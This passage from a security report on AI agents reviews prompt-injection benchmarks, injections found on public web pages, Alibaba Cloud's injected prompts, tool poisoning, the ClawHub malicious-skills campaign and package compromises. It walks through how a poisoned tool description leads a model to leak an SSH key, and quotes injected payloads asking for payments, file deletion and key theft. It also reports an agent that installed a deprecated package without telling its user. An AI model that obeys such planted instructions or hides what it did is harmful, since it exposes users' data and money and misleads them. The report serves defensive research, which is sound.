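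New attackers can succeed where earlier ones failed. On a copy of the Gray Swan arena, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it had not seen in training, whereas human attackers had succeeded in only a small share of them. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models once those models score near the maximum. TechFeed reports that Anthropic and its partners introduced the 1,130-attack set because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on its predecessor. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with predefined behaviours and attacks that do not adapt give a false sense of security. He works at Gray Swan, which sells an alternative to such tests, but GPT-Red's results support his argument.

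Figures that seem to conflict may also measure different things. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's newest model resisted more than 97% of attacks on several indirect-injection benchmarks, yet Gray Swan's set broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20% of the time. The first figure is for single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 20% within 15 attempts would mean about 1.5% per attempt, which is compatible with 97% resistance.

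### Attacks on a running OpenClaw

Most of these tests use simulated tools or replay recorded conversations. For the PASB benchmark in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead attacked a working copy of OpenClaw. They took 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do serious damage, for example by sending email, moving money or exporting data. In each test, the user made an unrelated request, and the result of the first tool call contained an instruction to use one of those skills. An attack counted as successful if OpenClaw called that skill.

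The simplest injections worked 34 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, and a combination of techniques worked 53 to 67% of the time. Simple defences in the prompt lowered these rates but did not stop the attacks. With the better of the two defences the researchers tried, the combined attack still succeeded 22% of the time against the worst-performing model.

They also attacked the agent's memory, with 40 test cases for each kind of attack. They changed a chosen entry in long-term memory in 60 to 72% of cases, confirming the changes by checking the files on disk, and extracted long-term entries in 54 to 63%. The memory edits used direct injection, so they represent an attacker with access to the owner's chat rather than a stranger whose web page the agent reads.

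These percentages are a poor guide to OpenClaw with a current model. The three models tested (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) date from 2024, and the paper doesn't say how many runs each average is based on, writing only "N". PASB is better evidence about the harness, because it shows that when the model followed the injected instructions, OpenClaw called the dangerous skill or rewrote the memory file.

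### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 39% chance in a hundred. At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance in ten attempts is about 59%. Even a rate that seems negligible for one message may therefore be a significant risk for a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone all year.

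The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Anthropic's published results provide a check on it. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the tests described above.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
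| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and the error is largest after many attempts. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 1% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula predicts that an attacker who makes a thousand attempts on one task has a 99% chance of success. The actual chance is about 50%, because attacks on the immune half never succeed. Opus 4.5 was uneven in this way in the competition, where no attack on it succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

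Attempts can also be too similar to count separately, because repeatedly rewording a trick that a model resists adds very little to the attacker's chances. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools that produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on the same small model. The researchers concluded that the tools tended to find a trick and then reuse it in new words. One tool passed its own check for variety by changing capital letters. Gray Swan's count of 8,648 has a similar weakness, since Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario.

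An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, and can stop experimenting once something works. In the competition, successes against several models began to accumulate faster after thousands of attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

Whether attempts succeed independently hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care who his victims are. If he sends an email to 10,000 agents and it has a 0.5% chance of working on each, he will get 50 victims on average, even if the successes are clustered.

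### From a competition to a real mailbox

Dziemian and colleagues reasonably call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. A stranger writing to the personal agent would know less than the participants did and would rarely learn how it had responded. The researchers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, and they ran most models without the step-by-step reasoning that may help a model notice an attack.

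Yet beginners' clumsy attempts lower the competition's average success rate, whereas a criminal would test his email in private and send only the version that worked. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the averages also depend on what a few people chose to try. If an attacker has refined his email on a similar agent, the rates at which proven attacks carried over are probably a better guide than 0.5%.

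Testing only a single turn is another limitation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models using either single prompts or longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversations, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in 3.6% and 16.2%. The models also ranked differently in the two tests. The attackers talked to the models directly, which the author of a web page can't do, but someone who exchanges several emails with an agent comes close.

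These tests cannot measure what share of the messages in an ordinary mailbox contain an injection. Without that number, nobody can use a success rate to estimate how likely a given owner is to suffer an attack this year.

### Capability and robustness

Dziemian and colleagues found only weak evidence that more capable models resist more attacks. Across the 13 models in the competition, higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, went with slightly lower attack success rates. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

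Greater capability seemed to help more among models from the same developer. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's largest model, 1.0% against the middle one and 1.3% against the smallest. But those models share much of their training, and the researchers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability.

Later results fit this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of its series, was barely harder to break than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, even though OpenAI had reported that it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. Google's models improved a lot in about a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the first competition. When the attacks were rerun, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor. Gemini 4 Argon led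 the tracker in December 2026.

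## Injected instructions found in real use

Tests show what an attacker could do to an agent, but not how often anyone tries. Researchers have therefore looked for real injections, mostly on web pages. Finding text planted for an agent to read doesn't show that any agent obeyed it, and an agent can obey without doing damage, for example by adding a joke to a summary.

In the Cline case, planted text did lead to unwanted software on users' machines, but the attack also required several other vulnerabilities.

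### Searching the web for injections

In April 2026, Google published the results of a scan of the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums, including their comments. The archive skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawlers, so it contains little social media. It also contains no private email, so the scan could not have found a malicious message sent to the personal agent's mailbox.

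Most text that looks like an injection is harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google dealt with this in three steps. A program first picked out pages with phrases common in injections, such as "if you are an AI" or a request to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified the intent of each passage and judged whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results.

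The scan found pranks, such as invisible text telling agents to change their tone, and requests that AI summaries include useful context. Businesses had planted text to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Marketing software had apparently generated some of this text. Other sites tried to keep agents away. One lured them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources.

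Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number aimed to steal data, and the example in the post came from a site owner running an experiment. Others contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google's researchers thought unlikely to work. Google's researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

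That suggests most of the authors were amateurs, but the search started from well-known phrases, so it would find crude injections more easily than well-written pretexts that avoid those phrases. Google acknowledges that its scan may have missed less common wordings.

The researchers repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure counts planted text, not hijacked agents or victims. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google also didn't state in the post whether the researchers adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If the snapshots grew from 2 to 3 billion pages, that would be more than enough to produce a 32% rise, even if injections were no more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open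 web as slowly filling up with traps for agents, which may be right, but the 32% figure is weak evidence for it.

### What the planted text asks for

Forcepoint, a security company, published ten examples from live websites in the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, found them with a similar search for common phrases. Grouped by aim, they are:

| Aim | Number | What the text asked an agent to do |
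|---|---|---|
| Payment | 2 | Send $5,000 through PayPal; make a donation through a payment link |
| File deletion | 1 | Run a shell command that deletes a folder, apparently of backups |
| Key theft | 1 | Send the author a secret API key |
| Unauthorized access | 1 | Open an administration page, supposedly for a security assessment |
| Refusal | 2 | Refuse to answer, because of a supposed copyright ban or a string resembling an Anthropic control code |
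| Promotion | 2 | Send readers to the site; credit its author and suggest contacting him for work |
| Altered answers | 1 | Change what the agent writes about the page |

Some of these instructions seem less criminal when read closely. The text with the request for an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle. The copyright notice includes a request for a poem about corn, and the supposed control code is labeled "AI funnies".

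The PayPal text is more worrying because it gives a link, an amount and the steps for completing the payment. Sewani argues that someone who writes such exact instructions intends them to work immediately, but a person running an experiment might write the same thing, and no payment is known to have been made. He found text on pages and reports no agent that acted on it, so his conclusion that in every case "a real-world action executes" goes beyond his evidence. He also infers organized tooling from similar wording on different sites, but people copying a joke or a published example would produce the same similarity.

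*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases. They include the same PayPal text, so the two companies' lists overlap and should not be added together. Other pages told agents to buy running shoes, subscribe their users to a paid plan, or delete their database. Another posed as the official site of a popular betting company. A spa asked for only positive reviews, a job candidate asked to be labelled "extremely qualified", and one author asked for the word "cabbage" five million times.

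Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% tried to make an agent produce irrelevant output, which was the most common aim. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, and 9.5% tried to get past automated content checks. More than a third of the injections were in plain view, and 85.2% relied on social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, so a command to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent has ever run it.

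The clearest case of criminal intent is an advertisement that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page sold military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text was meant to convince any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden or encoded in different ways, so that one might get through if a filter caught the others. The target was an automated ad checker, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on one in real use.

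### Injection tools for sale

In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint said that criminals on closed forums were developing and selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). An August report, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), repeats Proofpoint's finding but does not independently confirm it.

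An advertisement shows that a seller expects to find buyers, not that the tool works or that anyone has used it successfully. Outsiders can't easily check what Proofpoint saw on closed forums, and the company sells protection against email attacks. Criminal sellers also exaggerate. Rapid7 reports that WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, shut down in August 2023 and that copycats then sold products under its name. There is little independent evidence of what many criminal AI tools can do.

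Forum posts could also understate the problem. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports the security company Flashpoint's finding that much criminal AI tooling has disappeared from public view, though this finding is about AI tools in general.

ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* (2026), an automated news summary, describes criminals testing hidden text in emails and documents, though their main targets are still people. This is weak evidence, but it covers private channels that a web scan cannot reach.

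### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

In December 2026, injected instructions turned up in the replies to Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. Customers use this tool to manage rented servers, storage and bills, and an agent with shell access can run it for them.

A developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that some of his queries had begun to fail after about an hour of normal use. Instead of the usual answers, he got a 7,153-byte block of text, purportedly from an "analysis proxy". According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained instructions for the agent to report the computer's login name, the user's email address for code changes, the public network address and the location of the project's code. The agent was also supposed to report its name and model, its task, the instructions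 it was working under and the tools it could use, although the queries required none of this information.

The developer then tested whether someone had tampered with his connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program, which confirmed that the server had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the prompt also came back through curl, a general-purpose program for web requests, if the request included the official tool's exact identifying string. When he changed the version number in that string, the prompt disappeared. These tests suggested that the prompt came from Alibaba's own servers, but the results came from one person's machine and another forum user could not reproduce them.

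Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompt. It explained that frequent calls through an agent had triggered a risk-control rule, which blocked the calls and requested details of the environment where the task was running. The company said it wanted to study suspicious automated traffic to identify attacks more accurately, and would use the information only for security. It promised to limit such countermeasures to cases with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

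Under this explanation, a high rate of requests should have triggered the prompt, yet the developer also got it from a single request with the right identifying string. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but the available evidence neither confirms this nor rules it out. The company also asked for far more than it would need just to slow down a customer sending too many requests.

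Whatever the motive, this was indirect prompt injection, because a tool result contained instructions to hand over data that the user had not agreed to share. Unlike with the web pages, the sender is known and has admitted it. The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. Limiting an agent to trusted services would not have kept this prompt out, because it came from the service the customer was paying for.

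### Why there are few confirmed victims

Of these findings, only the Cline case includes a confirmed victim, possibly because attackers have had little to gain. Google argues that injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. The planted text partly supports this, since much of it is jokes, self-promotion and crude commands. But a scan of public web pages would not find a polished injection that a criminal emailed to a few chosen agents.

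Defences may also be working. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested rarely obeyed a plain fake request from the user, and many of the planted texts are no more sophisticated than that. Letting current agents read the pages and recording what they do would test this directly, but the published findings from Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42 include no such test. Even if agents ignored every page, they might still obey text that an attacker had first refined against a strong model.

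Other attacks may succeed without anyone noticing. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, showed in a laboratory that hidden text in an email could control an unprotected summarizer with no visible sign. Similarly, a recruiter whose agent has obeyed hidden text in an application sees only a favourable rating. Payments and deleted files are harder to miss. The owner of a PayPal account would probably notice that $5,000 was missing, even if she blamed a bug or her own carelessness. If the pages asking for payments or deletion worked often, some victims would probably have complained by now. The same argument doesn't apply to stolen data or biased answers, because victims may not notice them.

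Victims and companies may also not disclose what they know. The Alibaba prompts became public only because a developer noticed strange output and posted about it. Researchers who scan the web see only the pages, while the agents' owners and providers may have logs of what the agents did.

Low effort by attackers and working defences are both plausible explanations for the crude injections on public pages, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The two are also linked, because criminals have less reason to try an attack that they expect models to resist. For email and other private channels, the evidence doesn't show whether attacks went unnoticed, went unreported or never happened. Providers could narrow this down by searching their logs for agents that received known injections and checking what those agents did next.

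## Malicious tools, skills and software packages

An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it, but if he gets the owner or her agent to install something he made, the harness may load his text in every session.

### What each component brings with it

An MCP server supplies both text and code. The harness fetches the names, parameters and descriptions of each server's tools and keeps them in a single list, as *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains. The model chooses a tool by reading these descriptions.

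An MCP server's code may run on the publisher's machines or on the owner's. To start a local server, the harness runs a command from its settings. According to a Russian news report, Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026), Ox Security found that the harness runs this command even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and gets an error message only afterwards. Ox called this a vulnerability, while Anthropic, MCP's developer, called it expected behaviour. Either way, adding a local server means running someone else's program with the owner's permissions, unless a sandbox restricts it.

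A skill is mostly text. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a skill's three layers: metadata that helps the agent decide when to use it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting files such as scripts and templates. A skill with no scripts can still do damage, because the agent uses its own tools to carry out the instructions.

Some of the code in a software package can run before anyone uses the package. In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into two versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. In version 1.82.7, the stealer ran only when a program imported the infected part of the library. In version 1.82.8, it was in a file that Python processes at startup, so installing the package was enough to trigger it, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

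### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Researchers at Invariant Labs discovered the technique, and *The Model Context Problem* (2026) illustrates it with a calculator. On the personal agent, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker publishes an MCP server with a calculator that works. After the usual explanation, the tool's description contains an instruction to read the owner's SSH key, a file that logs her in to other machines, and include it with each calculation.
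2. The owner installs the server. She sees a calculator, because few people read the full descriptions that the harness sends to the model.
3. She asks for a sum. The model treats the instruction as part of how the calculator works, reads the key with its file tool and adds it to the call.
4. The attacker's server receives the key and returns the correct answer.

If the server ran on the owner's machine without a sandbox, its code could read the key directly. Poisoning is therefore most useful to an attacker whose server runs elsewhere, or in a sandbox that blocks access to the owner's files, because the model then fetches data that the server cannot reach.

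MCPTox, a benchmark published in August 2025, tested 20 agents with 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against several models and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better. All of these models are old, and newer ones resist injection in tool results far better, but that improvement may not carry over fully to tool descriptions. A model has good reason to ignore commands in a search result, but it relies on a tool's description to learn how to use the tool.

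A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses other tools, since the model reads all the descriptions together. The calculator's description might claim that an office rule requires copying every outgoing email to a certain address. When the owner asks the agent to write to the plumber, the model calls her genuine mail tool and adds the attacker as a recipient. The agent never has to use the calculator, and someone who inspects the mail tool will find nothing wrong with it, so checking each server separately would miss the connection between them.

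A publisher can also wait until the owner has approved a tool and then change it. When the harness fetches the tool's description again in a later session, the server returns different text. A harness can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved description (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and asking the owner to approve the tool again if the hash changes. But if the server runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can leave the description alone and change what the code does with the owner's data.

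### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. When OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, publishing there took only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, according to techtrenches.dev's *AI Agent Platforms*. The registry had no security review and no code signing (a way for users to check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since).

Criminals uploaded skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools and other useful software. Many included a fake setup step that told users to download a program or paste a command into the terminal before using the skill. Doing so installed the password stealer. The trick resembles older malware scams, but the agent also receives the skill's instructions, so it could present the setup step to its owner as its own advice or carry it out with its shell tool.

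Koi Security found the campaign, which became known as ClawHavoc. In January 2026 it audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from one coordinated attack, according to gentic.news. Other audits soon produced different numbers, including one by the security company Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* credits the highest count to Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

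| Auditor | Date | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | January 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious |
| Snyk | Early February 2026 | 3,984 | 534 with critical security issues; human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious |
| Koi Security, second scan | Mid-February 2026 | Over 10,000 | Over 820 malicious |
| Antiy CERT | February 2026 | Not given by Obot | 1,184 malicious |

The count of over 820 is usually attributed to Koi's second scan, made after the registry had grown several times larger. If so, the number of malicious skills more than doubled while their share fell from about 12% to 8%. Antiy's figure seems to include everything malicious that had ever appeared on the registry, even if ClawHub had since removed it, which would explain why it is higher than a count of the malicious skills available on one day. The audits overlap, so adding their results together would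 count some skills more than once.

The share of skills counted as unsafe depends on the definition. Snyk's scan found critical issues in 13% of skills, but human reviewers confirmed only 2% as malicious. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. This measures something different, because an honest author can write a skill with a security flaw. None of these figures measures how many people installed the malware.

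At first, OpenClaw let users report suspicious skills and hid those with several reports. In February it began sending skills to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, and blocking any it flagged as malicious. This helps against known malware inside a skill. But a ClawHub skill could direct the user to malware stored elsewhere, so its own files might contain only a link and persuasive text. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning would miss some threats, including some prompt injections.

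### Why code scanners miss harmful prose

Malware scanners look for known malicious files or suspicious operations in code, so they can miss an English sentence that tells an agent to send a folder to a web address. The same sentence may be legitimate in a backup skill but data theft in a calculator, so a scanner has to check whether the instruction fits the skill's purpose.

Ox Security examined this problem in *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It covered MCP servers, skills and packages from two public registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results for the components that Ox flagged:

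| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. A scanner that checked only for code that runs on installation would have found nothing in any of the flagged skills, partly because a skill's scripts normally run only when the agent calls them. This doesn't mean that skills never contain malicious code.

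These percentages apply only to the components Ox flagged, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain an injection. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, the share of all servers containing an injection would be about one in 450. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flagged components "suspicious" but doesn't explain how Ox selected them. Island, which sells a secure browser, used a different method and found signs of injection or manipulated output in about 3.3% of all the server builds it examined. Ox sells software supply-chain security, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

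Scanning code is harder still when outsiders can't get it. Ox reported that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so outsiders couldn't check which code was running. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't make clear whether the MCP percentages cover all servers or only flagged ones.

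Ox also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. If that is right, comparing a component with an earlier version would miss most of the malicious ones, because they never had a clean version. Changes after approval are a risk, but they may account for only a small part of the problem. The study could have undercounted these changes, since a publisher can change a remote server without leaving a new version to compare.

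Registries have done little to make up for this. In an earlier test reported by Xakep, Ox submitted a proof-of-concept MCP server to 11 marketplaces, and nine published it without noticing that it demonstrated an attack. The server contained no real malware, so the test doesn't show that the same sites would have accepted a password stealer.

Using a language model as the reviewer is a partial solution. The model can read a skill's prose and judge, for example, whether a calculator has any reason to ask for an SSH key. But the skill's author controls the text that the model reads and can include a prompt injection aimed at it, as someone did in the advertisement that Unit 42 found.

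### The compromise of Microsoft's Agent Framework

In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, on PyPI. The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month. Users could have avoided the ClawHub skills, which came from unknown publishers, by installing only from companies they trusted, but that rule would not have protected them from this attack.

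The last clean version, 1.26.0, came out on 12 November. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives the upload times for the attack on 17 November, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* gives how long PyPI took to respond to each version.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.1 |
| About 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it, 31 minutes after the upload |
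| 21:08 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.2 |
| About 21:16 | PyPI removes it, about eight minutes after the upload |

Aikido Security put the end at about 21:20, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), but Read confirms only that both versions were gone by 21:30. After the first version was removed, the attacker could still publish another.

Both versions used the same startup mechanism as the second LiteLLM attack, so Python ran the stealer every time it started, even if no program used Agent Framework. The package still depended on Microsoft's genuine core component, so everything worked normally. Uninstalling the package in the usual way could run the stealer again, because the uninstaller is a Python program.

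The stealer searched for passwords and keys in files and in the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity, a company that analysed the code, found no confirmation that any service had issued one. In the second version, the attacker restored Microsoft's original file and moved the trigger to a new file, so a search for the first version's file names would miss it (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026).

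Nobody has published a count of victims. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads from the package's average rate, but its own figures of 287 downloads an hour for 39 minutes give about 190. Read offers better evidence, reporting that the stealer sent its data to a free account on a public web service, which captured at most 50 requests. This limits what the attacker received at that address, but a single request from a company's build server, which assembles its software, could contain working keys to much of the company's infrastructure.

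Microsoft had not explained by 22 November how the attacker got in, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the project's source code was still closed to the public at the end of the month. StepSecurity found that, in an earlier incident in May, someone used the company's real publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of another official Microsoft package within 35 minutes. Read's team has not linked the two incidents.

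IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that both versions came from Microsoft's genuine PyPI account, so a check on the publisher would have passed them. A signature would have helped only if the attacker couldn't have produced it with the access he had. However, Read found no matching release in Microsoft's source code on GitHub, and the upload lacked the source archive that normally accompanies the package. An installer that accepted only packages traceable to a public build would probably have rejected both versions. This check would do less against the ClawHub criminals, who could build their own malicious skills in public and sign them.

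### Pinned versions

IT-Administrator also claims that lock files would not have protected anyone, which seems too strong. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program uses, usually with a hash of each, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. A project locked to 1.26.0 before the attack would not have installed 1.26.1 unless someone updated the lock file during those 39 minutes. StepSecurity itself advised users to pin the package to 1.26.0, so that the installer would use only that version.

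Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have avoided both versions, and probably the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI quarantined within hours. But waiting delays security fixes by a day too.

Pinning a program to one version often doesn't pin its dependencies, the other packages it needs. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that an MCP server pinned to one release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). The program that launched the server ignored the project's lock file and looked up the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption.

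Lagermann's team reviewed 35 MCP servers, and the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at launch, installation or build. A malicious dependency would then run with the server's access. On one workstation, the MCP servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. The 35 servers came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's own lab, so they don't represent all MCP servers.

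The team then installed five servers once from hashed lock files and switched off updates. Over two weeks and 457 starts, none of their packages changed. But 40 packages in one frozen server were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Somebody has to review and update a frozen server. A company can assign this to its staff, but the owner of a personal agent would have to do it herself.

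A pin also works only if the harness enforces it. In May 2026 the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin (a bundle of extensions) but didn't verify that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code while the pin appeared intact. In Claude Code and Codex, automatic updates could install the substituted code without any action by the user.

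The attack didn't work everywhere. GitHub, for example, blocks the naming trick that one version relied on. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but as of September Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without patching it (Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026)).

AIR demonstrated this bypass itself and did not report criminals using it. Control of the source seems easier to get. By its own count, AIR found 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and these skills reached 134,000 agents. An agent's owner who had checked the original author would have had no reason to check again.

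### Agents that install abandoned servers

An agent may choose which component to install. If its owner asks it to "set up a GitHub MCP", the model has to supply the package name. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of coding sessions and found agents installing servers that their developers had abandoned. In one case, the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic, which its maintainers had archived in May 2025, over the server that GitHub itself maintains.

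In 98% of the sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the abandoned server's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared in several harnesses and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to one product. Models learned the old names when those servers were current, and their weights don't change when a developer abandons one.

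Abandoned servers can put users at risk without being malicious, because nobody fixes their flaws. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in these servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a browser. An attacker with a successful prompt injection could use the flaw to run any command on the machine, even though the user had approved only web browsing. The maintainers declined to fix it because the project had ended. Glow Labs knew of no real attack using the flaw.

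The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. That total includes downloads by automated systems and repeated installations, so the number of users is smaller, but it shows that the packages are still widely used. Companies may not notice them, because security software treats a trusted program installing a public package as routine, and scanners that check a project's list of dependencies miss servers that the agent launches directly.

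Having the agent look up a package before installing it isn't a reliable safeguard. In one session the agent did so, and the registry returned a notice that the package was deprecated, meaning that its developers advise against using it. The agent installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The harness could instead enforce the check by refusing deprecated servers or requiring the user's approval. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, points out that this protects only the users of harnesses that adopt it. He says security companies can already add such a check to many harnesses, though this option would bring business to companies like his.

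The registry can't easily withdraw the packages. Under npm's rules, an owner can remove an established package only if nobody else owns it, no other public package depends on it, and weekly downloads are below 300. The abandoned GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week.

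## How attackers misuse an agent's own tools

An attacker who can steer an agent may not need to install anything, because the agent's existing tools can already do what the attacker wants. In tool misuse, the tool works as designed and the agent has permission to use it, but the call serves the attacker's purpose. The marketing email that made an agent mark a contract email as read is an example. The mail tool had no flaw and contained no malware, so patching or scanning it would not have helped.

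### Forms of misuse

The simplest form of misuse is an ordinary command with harmful arguments. Arguments are the details that the model fills in when it calls a tool. Until Anthropic fixed a flaw in June 2025, an attacker could make Claude Code send DNS requests without its user's approval. DNS is the system that looks up the server behind an internet name. A lookup sends the name to a server that the domain's owner controls, and the name can contain a stolen API key. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how a prompt injection could leak secrets from a developer's machine this way.

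An attacker can also combine individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence. The personal agent is allowed to read a bank statement in its owner's mail and to fill in forms on websites. An injection that combines the two can send the statement to a stranger, and a rule that checks each call separately would not block it. Wang and colleagues include such unsafe combinations in their survey of tool misuse in OpenClaw, along with repeated misuse and covert sending of data.

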